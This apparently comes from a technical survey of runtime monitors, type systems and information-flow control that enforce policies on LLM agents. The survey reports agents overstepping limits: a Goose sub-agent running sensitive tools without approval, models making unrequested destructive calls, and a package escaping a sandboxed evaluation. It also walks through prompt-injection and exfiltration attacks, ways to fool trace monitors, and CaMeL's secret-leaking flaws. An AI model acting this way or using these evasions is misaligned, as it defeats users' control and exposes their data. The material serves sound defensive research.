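The researchers applied such policies to recorded runs from existing benchmarks, using the established monitor MonPoly. They began with five general rules that require approval before any risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying money, sending data out, or operating a device. In AgentDojo's runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The rules also flagged 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of 483 chains of calls in which each call looks innocent by itself.

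These rules made little use of history. AgentDojo's tasks have only one user message, so the user cannot approve anything later. Every risky action therefore counted as unapproved, and a list of risky tools would have given the same verdicts. In contrast, over half of τ-bench's recorded conversations contain an approval before the agent changes any data.

More specific rules did depend on history. One flagged bank transfers only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data, and another flagged emails only if the recipient had never appeared in a directory field.

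| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer (banking) | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee (banking) | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any sending of data (office work) | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient (office work) | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The percentages for harmless runs come from only 25 banking runs and 46 office runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo's records, though, the narrower rules removed 112 false alarms from 2,076 harmless runs. They could not have added any, because they flag only what the broader rules already flag.

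An attacker can exploit a rule that relies on the trace. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in each flagged run that presented the attacker as an existing contact. This made the monitor accept 94% of the flagged payees and 99% of the flagged recipients. They then changed the rule to accept a name only if it came in the reply to a lookup that the agent had actually made. With this change, none of the planted lines worked, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. The new rule would not help if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup, or could also fake the lookup.

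None of the attack records contained timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test the timed rules. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the logic can express the policy, but it does not measure how often agents break it. In all these tests, the monitor read finished runs, so the results do not show what an agent would do after a refusal.

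### Tying a rule to an actual call

A monitor needs a way to identify which calls count as a transfer or a confirmation. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by searching their names for words like "delete" and "pay", and the results matched their hand labels exactly for 47 of 54 names. Two systems from 2026 use more careful methods, one with a fixed vocabulary and the other with a vocabulary taken from the run.

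*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which has a fixed set of tests for each call. `Call(refund)` is true if the agent is calling `refund`, `Num(refund, amount)` reads the amount, and `Cnt(refund)` counts the refunds so far. A contract combines these tests using words such as *always*, *until* and *eventually*, and ContrAgent turns the contract into an automaton.

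In one example, a contract forbids refunds before an approval and limits them to $42. If the agent has the approval but requests a $50 refund, the test `Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42` is false, so the monitor blocks the call. It can also return a message to the model stating which rule it broke and what to do instead. The automaton reads only whether each test is true or false. Counts and stored values are kept outside it so that its set of states stays finite.

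A contract also separates assumptions from guarantees. For example, the assumption might be that the policy service returns valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent stays within them. A failure report can then show whether the fault was in the service or the agent.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, take the vocabulary from the run itself. Their system converts each call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and an output. A language model then translates the written policy into rules that use only the actions, argument names and values in the run, and a solver checks the rules. Variables can connect two calls:

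```
prec( refund with order = x,  confirm with order = x )
```

This requires a confirmation for the same order before each refund, whatever the order number. In ContrAgent, the application would have to store the confirmed order under a named key and check the refund against it. If a customer confirmed two orders before the agent paid either refund, a single key would hold only one of those orders.

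Li and colleagues' main example is a driving system in which one step estimates the camera's motion and another uses the estimate to find moving objects. The policy requires the agent to validate the estimate before the second step uses it. In a recorded run, each call looked normal on its own, but the agent validated only the final output, so the second step used an unvalidated estimate. The solver returns the smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the run, which identifies the call to block.

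On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs. A language model that judged each run as a whole caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5. AgentSpec caught 34, and Progent, which limits each tool with permissions, caught 40. Without the link between rules and arguments, VIGIL's detection rate fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, so recognising which tool the agent called is not enough to catch many of the violations.

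VIGIL's solver gives an exact verdict on the rule it receives, but VIGIL can still err when the trace is incomplete or the rule is mistranslated. In one run, the agent called a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file. Both actions happened inside the script, so the trace recorded neither, which is a failure of complete mediation. In another, the policy restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model left out "bulk" when translating it, so VIGIL flagged a single harmless change.

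ContrAgent also uses a language model to draft contracts, but it does this before the run and translates them back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues tested it live on SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service. It completed 90% of permitted tasks and blocked 98% of forbidden ones. The unguarded agent completed 91% and blocked 32%, while an agent with the rules in its prompt completed 64% and blocked 94%. SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured trees of conditions, so the test provides little evidence of how well ContrAgent would translate an ordinary policy document.

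ContrAgent's results on AgentDojo should be read with similar caution. In replays of recorded runs from 22 models, it reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. It blocked actions aimed at a person or account that a tool's output had introduced, unless that target was on a list of legitimate targets. The researchers compiled the list partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a real shop would not have such solutions.

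### When a predicate is uncertain

All these systems work best when a program can read the relevant fact from a call or a database. But whether a customer has agreed to a particular change may be a matter of interpretation, in which case a classifier can only give a probability. Xiao and colleagues describe two systems that reason with probabilities. ShieldAgent turns policy documents into networks of rules with probabilities. ProbGuard uses a learned model of the agent to estimate the risk of a future violation, and intervenes when that risk passes a threshold.

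Such a verifier gives a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 95% that a customer has confirmed a refund and 90% that the customer owns the order. If the two errors are independent, the probability that both conditions hold is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. A host that required 90% would refuse the refund. If a host released 100 such refunds, about 14 would break the policy on average, provided the classifier's estimates are accurate, but an attacker would look for messages that make them inaccurate.

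A yes-or-no test does not remove this uncertainty. Concordat's keyword test treats "yes, but not that one" as full consent, and the protocol then enforces the wrong answer. For something like a refund, the shop can avoid much of the problem by asking the customer to press a button that shows the order and the amount. The monitor can then check for the button press instead of interpreting a sentence.

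## Do the limits survive when one agent hands work to another?

Goose, an open-source agent, can pass part of a task to a sub-agent. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 bug report about a session in which Goose needed the user's approval to run sensitive tools, but its sub-agent started in automatic mode and ran such tools without requesting it. The report comes from one user, though a maintainer acknowledged it.

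Agent products mostly deal with this through approval modes. According to its documentation, Goose lets sub-agents work in its autonomous mode and disables them in its approval modes. The page is undated, so this rule may predate the bug or be a response to it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, sub-agents inherit the parent's mode if it is one of three that let at least some tools run without asking the user. Modes like these apply to a whole agent, so they cannot give a sub-agent a narrow permission for a single task.

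The Goose sub-agent broke two requirements:

- A delegate's permissions must be contained in its parent's. The parent could run a sensitive tool only after asking, but the delegate could run one without asking.
- The parent's rules about order must also cover the delegate's actions. The rule "ask first" stopped applying when the call came from the delegate.

### Passing on less than the parent has

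Effect rows meet the first requirement at the point where the parent calls the delegate. Suppose the shop has a separate agent for paying refunds, and another step calls it:

```
refunder : Order → Receipt ! {refund}

notify = fun order →
  let r = refunder(order) in email(order.customer, describe(r))

notify's row       {refund} ∪ {email} = {refund, email}
the step's limit   {lookup, email}
```

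ETAS treats starting an agent as an ordinary function call, so the checker rejects `notify` even though the code of `notify` never mentions `refund`. The same applies to any agent that the refunder calls in turn.

With capabilities, a parent agent that holds both `customer` and `payments` can pass on only `customer`, so the delegate cannot pay anyone. Odersky and colleagues claim this advantage for TACIT, but none of their experiments involves one agent delegating to another.

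Checking that the delegate's row is contained in the parent's would not have caught the Goose bug. If `approve` asks the user and `run` runs a sensitive tool, the parent's row is {approve, run} and the delegate's is {run}, which is a subset. Unlike the parent, the delegate could use `run` without first using `approve`, but the check misses this because a row doesn't record order.

### Rules that follow the work

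In ETAS, a call adds the delegate's summary to the parent's at the point of the call. The Goose parent could have a rule like the shop's one-each policy, requiring a separate approval for every `run`. Then, if the delegate always runs a sensitive tool without asking, its summary is `run`, and the compiler rejects the parent that calls it. If a model chooses freely between reading and running, the summary is (read ⊔ run)*. Only some of the traces this summary allows obey the rule, so the compiler keeps a monitor.

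That monitor stays active during the call. If the delegate has its own specification, its monitor starts beside the parent's, and a request goes ahead only if both accept it. Here the delegate's specification allows any number of reads and runs:

```
                            parent's monitor   delegate's monitor
parent calls the delegate   none               start
delegate requests read      none               start
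delegate requests run       error              start
```

The program stops before the tool runs, so a delegate's specification can add restrictions but cannot remove the parent's. For the delegate to do useful work, its effect row must also include `approve`, and its approval requests must reach the person supervising the parent.

When the delegate returns, only its own monitor ends. The parent's monitor keeps its state, so the next delegate cannot reuse an approval that the first one used up. The effect of a limit therefore depends on which specification contains it. If the refunder's specification allows one refund, its monitor restarts at every call, and a parent that calls it three times can pay three refunds. The same limit in the parent's specification allows one refund in total.

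This protection depends on every tool request passing through the parent's monitor (complete mediation). If the parent starts its delegate as a separate process with its own connection to the tools, the delegate's requests bypass that monitor. None of the published ETAS tests runs a monitor across a delegated call, so the evidence for this protection is the formal semantics and its proofs.

### Budgets that nobody can spend twice

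Concordat, the typestate library from the previous section, limits how much each agent can use by giving it a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars. It deducts every model reply and tool call from the budget, and limits the length of the next reply to the tokens left. The run stops when any limited amount reaches zero.

If a parent gave its delegate a copy of its budget, the two could spend twice the intended amount. Concordat splits the budget instead:

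```
                     tokens    tool calls
parent before        50,000    10
delegate receives    20,000     4
parent after         30,000     6
```

The parent gives up whatever part of the budget the delegate receives, so the budget is linear, like the channel endpoints in session types. If the parent has a limit on some quantity, the delegate must also have a limit on that quantity.

Sikaroudi reports that version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts. A parent with 50,000 tokens could "give" its delegate −20,000 and end up with 70,000. The splitting rule was sound for positive numbers, but the code did not check that amounts were positive. That version also kept running after an agent had used up its dollar budget. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults and requires every amount to be finite and at least zero.

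Concordat checks budgets only at run time. Resource-aware session types, which specify the resource use of each step in a protocol, could show in advance whether a delegate's allowance covers its task, but Sikaroudi leaves static types for budgets to future work. The library also has no model prices, so the application has to report dollar spending.

A budget doesn't distinguish between actions, so a delegate with four tool calls might use them all for refunds. Concordat also leaves for future work the ability to hand over a partly finished session with the rest of its protocol. It therefore limits how much a delegate can use, but does not yet make the delegate follow the parent's protocol.

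### Three parties and one protocol

A parent in ETAS's formal language waits for its delegate to return, but many agents run side by side and exchange messages. Such a group can get stuck even when each agent follows its own rules. Multiparty session types, which Honda, Yoshida and Carbone introduced in 2008, address this with a global type, a single description of the whole conversation. An algorithm called projection then derives a local type for each party, containing only the messages that party sends or receives.

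A type-checker compares each party's program with its local type. Masters and Yoshida (2026), in *What is a Good Projection?*, list the intended guarantees: no party receives a message it cannot handle, the parties never deadlock, and every message that is sent or awaited eventually arrives. They count more than 25 programming languages with some form of multiparty session types.

In the shop, a requester could propose a refund, an approver could decide on it and a payer could carry it out:

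```
requester → approver : propose
approver → requester {
  approved : requester → payer : pay
             payer → requester : receipt
  denied   : end
}
```

Two of the projections are straightforward. As before, `!` means send and `?` means receive, but the other party's name now comes before the symbol.

```
approver    requester?propose . requester!{ approved : end,

denied   : end }

requester   approver!propose .
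            approver?{ approved : payer!pay . payer?receipt . end,
                       denied   : end }
```

The payer is the problem, because the two branches require different behaviour from it:

```
after approved   requester?pay . requester!receipt . end
after denied     end
```

The approver sends its decision only to the requester. After a denial, the payer should finish, but it cannot distinguish a denial from an approval whose `pay` message is still on its way. No single local type covers both cases, so projection fails.

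In standard multiparty systems, a party that is not involved in a choice must behave consistently in every branch. The simplest algorithms require its local types to be identical. More permissive ones let them differ if the party first receives a message that identifies the branch. One extra message provides that:

```
  denied   : requester → payer : cancel
```

The payer now has the local type `requester?{ pay : requester!receipt . end, cancel : end }`, and projection succeeds.

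This version is safe if all three programs have passed a type-checker. If an unchecked language model plays the requester, it could send `pay` after a denial, and the payer would accept it. A better design has the approver send `pay` or `cancel` to the payer directly:

```
requester → approver : propose
approver → requester {
  approved : approver → payer : pay
             payer → requester : receipt
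  denied   : approver → payer : cancel
}

payer       approver?{ pay    : requester!receipt . end,
                       cancel : end }
```

The payer now accepts `pay` only from the approver. If nobody can forge a message's sender, the requester cannot trigger a payment, whatever its model writes.

### Which projections are correct?

The guarantees depend on which of several projection algorithms a system uses. Masters and Yoshida report that Scalas and Yoshida found flawed soundness proofs in several papers, some about widely used projections. Researchers have also had to prove soundness again for each new algorithm.

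Masters and Yoshida replace these separate proofs with general criteria. Roughly, the criteria ensure two things at every point in a conversation:

- If the local types together can exchange a message, the global type allows that exchange, and the local types still match the global type afterwards.
- If the global type has a next step, the local types can take one too.

They prove that any projection meeting their criteria guarantees type soundness and freedom from deadlock. Of the published algorithms they examined, eight meet the criteria and four are incorrect. A checker that uses an incorrect algorithm can accept a group of programs that later reaches a state matching no global type, so developers who rely on it don't get the promised guarantee.

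A protocol may still be possible to implement when its projection fails. Another algorithm may accept it, or the developer may be able to express the same behaviour differently. Masters and Yoshida therefore compare algorithms by whether they can project some equivalent version of a protocol. They find that coinductive algorithms, which treat repetition as an infinite unfolding, handle strictly more protocols than inductive ones.

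Multiparty types can also serve as effects. McDermott and Yoshida (2026), in *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types*, treat sending and receiving messages as effects, like changing memory or raising an exception. Their system attaches to a piece of code its part of the conversation, where a row system would attach {refund}. The type of a call could then include the messages that a delegate will exchange on its parent's behalf. SafeMP, their small language for studying the theory, cannot store functions as values or pass a session from one party to another, so it does not yet cover delegation.

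### A projection that always exists

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) avoids failed projections by having the compiler add the missing messages. In its system, ZipperGen, a developer writes one workflow for all the agents. Model calls, tool calls and human decisions are actions with typed inputs and outputs, and the compiler doesn't examine how they work. Every condition and loop has one owner, the party that decides which way to go.

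The refund protocol looks like this in ZipperGen:

```
msg Requester(proposal) -> Approver(proposal)
act Approver : ok = decide(proposal)
if ok@Approver then {
  msg Approver(proposal) -> Payer(proposal)
  act Payer : receipt = refund(proposal)
  msg Payer(receipt) -> Requester(receipt)
} else { }
```

The annotation `@Approver` gives the decision to the approver. To project the `if`, the compiler lists every other party that appears in either branch, here the payer and the requester. It then makes the approver send both of them its decision before anything else happens in the branch. The payer's program becomes:

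```
receive the decision from Approver
if true    receive proposal ; refund ; send receipt to Requester
if false   nothing
```

The developer did not have to write a `cancel` message or notice that one was missing. The compiler always adds such broadcasts, so every well-typed workflow has a projection. This requires extra messages, up to one for every other party each time an owner decides.

Some of these messages are unavoidable. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, one agent tosses a coin to decide whether to continue a loop, and another performs a step in each round. The second agent cannot see the coin, so the first must tell it whether there will be another round.

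Bollig and colleagues prove that the projected programs do what the workflow describes, apart from the added messages, and that every partial run can continue to completion. They checked the proofs with Lean. The theorems concern runs that finish, so they assume that loops end and model calls return. The researchers leave timeouts to future work.

### Workflows that a model writes during the run

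ZipperGen can also let a model plan the work. The developer supplies a list of actions, and the model writes a workflow that assigns them to worker agents. ZipperGen checks the workflow's syntax and types, projects it and runs it. The model only has to write one valid workflow, whereas it would find it hard to write separate programs in which every message has a matching receiver in every branch. The deadlock guarantee applies to this workflow as it would to a handwritten one.

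Bollig and colleagues tested this by asking models to split the calculation (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 ÷ (3 − x) among three calculator agents, with x equal to 2 or 3. When x was 3, the last division was by zero, and the whole answer was supposed to be 0. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts to produce a valid workflow.

| Planning model | Runs with a valid workflow | Runs with the right answer |
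|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 0 each | 0 each |

All 28 valid workflows ran to the end, but six gave the wrong answer. Their planners had replaced only the division with 0, which gives −10. The test is small and uses older models, so it is weak evidence of how often current models would succeed. It does show that a workflow guaranteed to be free of deadlock can still calculate the wrong thing, because the compiler does not check whether the plan or any model's answers are correct.

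A generated workflow meets the first requirement fairly well. By default, it can use only the actions on the developer's list, and it cannot access the outer workflow's agents or variables. Nothing similar enforces the second requirement. If the list contains both `decide` and `refund`, the planner can write a valid workflow that pays a refund without asking for approval. In Bollig and colleagues' sample workflow, a person reviews a plan while another agent is already carrying it out. This is deliberate, because the review only affects the final report. With the same arrangement, however, the shop would pay refunds before the approver had decided. The shop could prevent this by offering the planner a single action that asks for approval and then pays.

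ZipperGen resembles choreographic languages, in which a programmer writes one global program and the compiler derives a program for each participant. Pact, a 2026 language by Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, applies this approach to groups of agents. According to Sikaroudi, Pact also analyses the agents' choices with game theory, the study of what participants with their own aims would choose. This would be useful when different companies run the agents, since no company can assume that the others will run the programs the compiler derived for them.

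### Combining protocols that different groups wrote

Agents often communicate through several public protocols at once. An agent might use MCP for its tools and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) to reach other agents, and no global type covers the combination.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines these two protocols and three others. Its system, AgentThread, extracts requirements from the specifications, partly with machine assistance, and turns them into state-machine models. A model checker searches the models for runs that break a security property. Where possible, the system then replays those runs against real software. One property for combined protocols is that authority never grows as it passes from one protocol to another, which is the containment requirement again.

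The researchers report 35 problems in the individual specifications, supported by 80 tests of implementations, and 30 more that appear only when protocols are combined. Not all of these problems violate a standard, because while some of the properties they checked come from a specification's mandatory rules, others come from its recommendations or from the researchers' own list of what a secure protocol needs. MCP, for instance, recommends getting the user's consent but does not require it, so a host that let a sub-agent skip consent, as in the Goose report, would not break the standard.

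Their main example comes from the security company Snyk. An agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to convert files to Markdown, a simple text format. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them:

```
fetch server      fetch(web page)
Markdown server   convert(private local file)
fetch server      fetch(attacker's address, with the file's contents)
```

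Each call is valid, and neither server receives all three. A monitor at the fetch server would record only the two fetches, and one at the Markdown server only the conversion. A monitor in the host would receive all three calls, so it could apply Schneider's rule that a program may send nothing after reading a private file. But Zheng and colleagues find that none of the five protocols makes anyone responsible for enforcing rules that cross protocol boundaries.

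The host's monitor is no help when the delegate runs on another company's computers, because the host receives only the delegate's messages. The shop must then rely on the other company's description of what its agent does. It can reduce that dependence by keeping the payer and the approver on its own side, so that the outside agent can propose a refund but cannot pay one.

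## What can an agent still do wrong inside its limits?

The agent can do harm even if the shop's compiler has no bugs and every proof about its type system is right. The proofs depend on the tools being labelled correctly and on the agent having no way to act except through the checked interface. When both conditions hold, a permitted action can still pay the wrong person or send out private data.

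### Who decides what a tool does?

A checker takes each operation's declared effect as given. For tools that agents reach through MCP, whoever wrote the server supplies the labels. MCP calls them annotations and defines four:

```
readOnlyHint      the tool changes nothing
destructiveHint   the tool may delete or overwrite something
idempotentHint    repeating a call has no further effect
openWorldHint     the tool deals with outside parties, such as websites
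```

*Small agents should know what their tools do* points out that the MCP specification makes these hints advisory. The agent's host usually cannot see the server's code, and a dishonest server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. A host that runs read-only tools without asking for approval would then delete the files. Honest labels can also be too vague. The paper cites a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that many are annotated, but too coarsely to show what a call does.

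One remedy is to find the labels by experiment. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) did this for the 128 functions in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark in which models operate simulated services such as a file system and a trading account. They ran each function from many starting states and compared the service before and after. They labelled a function a read if it never changed anything and a write otherwise, and counted a write as idempotent if repeating the call changed nothing further. This gave 79 reads and 49 writes. Surprisingly, copying a file was not idempotent, but deleting one was, because the second attempt fails and changes nothing.

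The method needs a disposable copy of the service, because testing whether a payment tool is idempotent on the live service could mean paying twice. The method can also miss an effect that occurs only in a state the researchers never tried.

Whether a write is destructive is a matter of judgment. Kovalenko and Redchych define a destructive write as one that cannot be undone or that reaches a third party, and had two people and two language models apply the definition separately. All four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. Both models counted overwriting a file as destructive but not removing an empty folder, and both people did the reverse. The final labels count a function as destructive if any of the four did. By those labels, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 201 unrequested destructive calls, compared with 70 by one person's labels. A company that writes a rule about "destructive" tools should therefore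 list the tools it means.

### Do models act on the labels?

BFCL's score depends on the final state of the services, so a model loses no points for deleting a file and recreating it. Kovalenko and Redchych rescored recorded runs, failing any conversation that contained an unrequested destructive call or repeated a non-idempotent write. On the basic tasks, Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell from 77.0% to 62.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and took the lead.

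They then added the labels to the tool descriptions and reran eight models on all 800 conversations. No model's accuracy changed significantly. Unrequested destructive calls fell for three models and rose for five. The prompt did not tell the models to use the labels, so an explicit instruction might have worked better.

In another experiment, a scripted user answered the models' questions. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with the user's confirmation before every such call. The user had already requested these actions, so going ahead was often reasonable, but a shop that wants a separate confirmation cannot expect models to ask for it by default.

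Training helps only with familiar tools. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, the same researchers built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools, each labelled as pure, read, write or destructive. A program replays each run to check that the agent got a confirmation before every destructive call, did not repeat a non-idempotent write, and read whatever it was about to change. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on correct runs and then tested it in the office and in an online shop whose tools it had never seen:

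| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| Shop tasks completed | 74.4% | 82.6% |
| Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks | 7 | 24 |

In the office, the untrained model deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in 498 tasks, and an early trained version never did. In the shop, training made the model more capable but less careful. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before destructive actions in general. When the labels were written into the descriptions and the tools' names were varied during training, the model made 19 unconfirmed calls instead of 24, which is not a significant difference. Three other small models also became less careful in the shop after training.

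It is safer for the host to enforce the labels itself. It can refuse any unconfirmed destructive call, and treat as destructive any tool that lacks a label from someone it trusts.

### One operation that hides many

Suppose the shop gives its agent a command shell:

```
run : Command → Text
```

The row {run} is the same whether the command lists some files or uploads the customer database. No single label suits the operation either. Labelling it read-only would be wrong, and labelling it destructive would require an employee to approve every harmless listing. Odersky and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests stop reading them.

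The shop could replace `run` with narrower operations, such as `listFiles` and `runTests`. That makes the row more informative, but a test suite is a program that the agent may have edited. Odersky and colleagues require capabilities to cover every safety-relevant effect unless something else contains it during the run. For `runTests`, that could be an operating-system sandbox with one folder and no network. The sandbox's settings, not the name `runTests`, then limit what the operation can do.

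Such settings can be wrong, as they were in a 2026 evaluation that was supposed to be offline, where a Claude model's package reached PyPI. A simple precaution is to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the agent starts, and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

### The right action with the wrong arguments

The shop's owner tells the agent to pay the invoice in `march.txt`. The agent has to read the file to find the supplier's account number. If an attacker has added an instruction to the file to pay a different account, the agent may pay the attacker. The row {readFile, pay} and the trace `readFile, pay` are the same whether the agent pays the supplier or the attacker, and the owner did ask for a payment.

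Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, limit an action by its type, target, scope, arguments and number of calls. For this request, the limits might be:

```
type        pay
target      the account in the invoice's account field
scope       the shop's business account
arguments   amount = the invoice's total
calls       1
```

A language model writes these limits, as part of a contract, before the agent reads anything from outside. The model's only inputs are the user's request and a fixed list of tools. An ordinary program then checks the contract for gaps, such as a recipient with no permitted source.

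During the run, outside data can fill in a value that the contract left open, but it cannot add an action or raise the number of calls. When the agent proposes a payment, the host compares the account and amount with the permitted fields of the invoice. An account from the line the attacker added does not match those fields, so the host refuses the call. If both match, the host issues a permission for one call with exactly these arguments. After the call, the host checks what the tool did against the permission. The task counts as finished only when every required step has passed this check.

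None of the 949 attack cases from AgentDojo succeeded against TraceGrant, while 9.6% succeeded against an agent with no defence. TraceGrant's agent also completed more of the users' tasks under attack (77.3% compared with 73.1%), but fewer without attacks (80.7% compared with 85.3%). On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, TraceGrant reduced attack success from 85% to zero. Those attacks offer the agent a malicious tool, and TraceGrant had fixed its list of tools before the benchmark added any, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

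These attacks were not designed to beat TraceGrant, so Liao and colleagues also wrote 100 that were. Two succeeded:

- The user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had replaced the account number in the bill itself. The contract allowed the account to come from that bill, so the payment passed every check.
- The user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice, in which the attacker had planted a new account. The contract limited the amount but not the recipient, which was an optional argument of the tool.

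The second fault is easy to fix by rejecting any contract that omits an argument that can redirect an action. The researchers had compared the contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks with handwritten ones and found none too permissive, so the handwritten contracts may have had the same gap. The first fault is harder to fix, because the host would need either another source for the supplier's account, such as the shop's own records, or a person to confirm any change.

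### Checking arguments before the run

A compiler can check some relations between arguments in advance. A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type, and a parameterised effect adds arguments to an operation's name. The shop could give `refund` both:

```
refund : (o : Order, m : {Amount | m ≤ o.price}) → Receipt ! {refund(o)}
```

The checker accepts `refund(order, order.price)` and rejects `refund(order, 2 * order.price)`. If a model supplies the amount `m`, the compiler cannot prove the condition, so the programmer has to add a test:

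```
if m ≤ order.price then refund(order, m) else askEmployee(order, m)
```

The condition holds inside the first branch, whatever number the model produced. The type has made the programmer include a run-time check where one was needed.

Parameterised effects would also help with approvals. They distinguish the trace `approve(p), write(p)` from `approve(p), write(q)`, so a compiler could catch a workflow that asks a person to approve one patch and then writes another. ETAS leaves this to the host's grant check. These methods only relate values inside the program to each other, so they can ensure that the agent pays the account in the invoice but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

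### An honest reply and a leak

Here are two functions that read a private file and then answer a customer:

```
reply = fun (file, asker) →
  let text = read(file) in email(asker, "We will answer by Friday.")

leak = fun (file, asker) →
  let text = read(file) in email(asker, text)
```

Both have the row {read, email} and the trace `read, email`. Both also write to the customer who asked, so checking the recipient doesn't distinguish them. They differ in where the text of the email comes from.

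Information-flow control gives each value a label and passes the label on to everything computed from the value. Suppose `S` marks secret data and `U` marks untrusted data:

```
text of a private file          S
text of a stranger's message    U
a summary of both together      S, U
"We will answer by Friday."     no label
```

The shop can then make `email` reject any text with the label `S`, which stops `leak` and allows `reply`. It can also make `pay` reject an account with the label `U`, so that a stranger's message cannot determine who gets paid. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper protects secrets in a similar way, but mostly through type checks before the run.

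Labels have to follow decisions as well as data. A program that emails the word "Yes" only if a customer's balance is over $1,000 reveals something about the balance, even though the word itself wasn't taken from secret data. So the system has to add the condition's label to everything the program does inside the branch.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines such labels with two models. One model writes a program from the user's request and never reads untrusted data, while the other reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the tool calls against a policy.

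However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found ways for secrets to escape from CaMeL. One is a program like this, adapted from an example of the 1970s:

```
other = true
rich  = true
if balance > 1000 then other = false
if other then rich = false
if rich then email(stranger, "Yes")
```

With a balance of $5,000, the third line makes `other` false and gives it the label `S`. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and has no label, and the email goes out. With a balance of $50, the third line does nothing, the fourth makes `rich` false, and no email goes out. The stranger learns whether the balance is over $1,000, because CaMeL labels a variable only in the branch that runs.

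The other leak happens outside the interpreter, in ordinary Python code that lets the model try again when the policy blocks a program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. Twenty such answers are enough to work out a six-digit code. The interpreter's labels cannot prevent this because the retry loop does not track them, which is another failure of complete mediation.

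FIDES, a 2025 system by Manuel Costa, Boris Köpf and colleagues, has a proved guarantee, but only for one fixed agent loop. According to Garby and colleagues, it by design does not track secrets through conditions, so a one-word "Yes" could leak information about a secret.

### A theorem that covers code the model writes

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee for agents of any design, including those that write and run their own code. They defined LLMbda, a small language in which every value has a label and a conversation with a model is part of the program's state. The conversation's label combines the labels of everything the program has sent to the model.

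Suppose the agent sends a stranger's complaint to the model:

```
complaint                             U
conversation, after sending it        U
the model's reply                     U
anything done by code in the reply    U
```

If the reply contains code that tries to pay someone, `pay` blocks the payment because even the decision to pay has the label `U`. To keep the label out of the main conversation, the program can fork that conversation, have the model read the complaint in the temporary copy, and then return to the original. A programmer can therefore choose to isolate untrusted text at any point, whereas CaMeL and FIDES have this isolation built into their design.

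LLMbda also prevents CaMeL's first leak. A program inside a secret branch stops with an error if it tries to add to a conversation that has no `S` label.

The main theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that inputs an observer may not see cannot affect the results the observer does see. Two complications make it harder to state. A language model is random, so the theorem has to compare probabilities. A run may also never finish, or stop because of a policy, and the theorem allows secrets to influence whether that happens. It says that for every observer:

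```
if    two starting points look the same to the observer
then  some set of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, is at least
      as high as both programs' probabilities for every visible result
```

Suppose an outsider can see only whether the agent approves a request, and two runs differ only in a customer's secret balance:

| | approved | refused | unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| low balance | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
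| high balance | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| higher of the two | 0.7 | 0.2 | |

The last row adds up to 0.9, so the theorem permits this difference, which could be due entirely to different runs failing to finish. If the high balance gave 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the last row would add up to 1.6, which the theorem rules out. If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. In general, the statistical distance between them is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.3 here.

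The theorem makes no assumption about how the model behaves, so it holds even if the model cooperates with an attacker. Garby and colleagues proved in Lean both the theorem and that the interpreter that runs the agents matches the definition of the language. But LLMbda treats tools and data sources as parts of the program. A real mail server has to behave like the one in the program, and somebody has to label the data correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

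### When untrusted data has to count

Strict tracking rules out some useful work. An agent that pays an invoice must take the account from a file labelled `U`, so `pay` rejects it. LLMbda therefore lets a program endorse a value, which removes the `U`. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data cannot release secrets. They also suggest restricting what a program endorses. If a program sorts emails into eight fixed categories and endorses only the category, an attacker can influence which category it chooses but cannot insert text.

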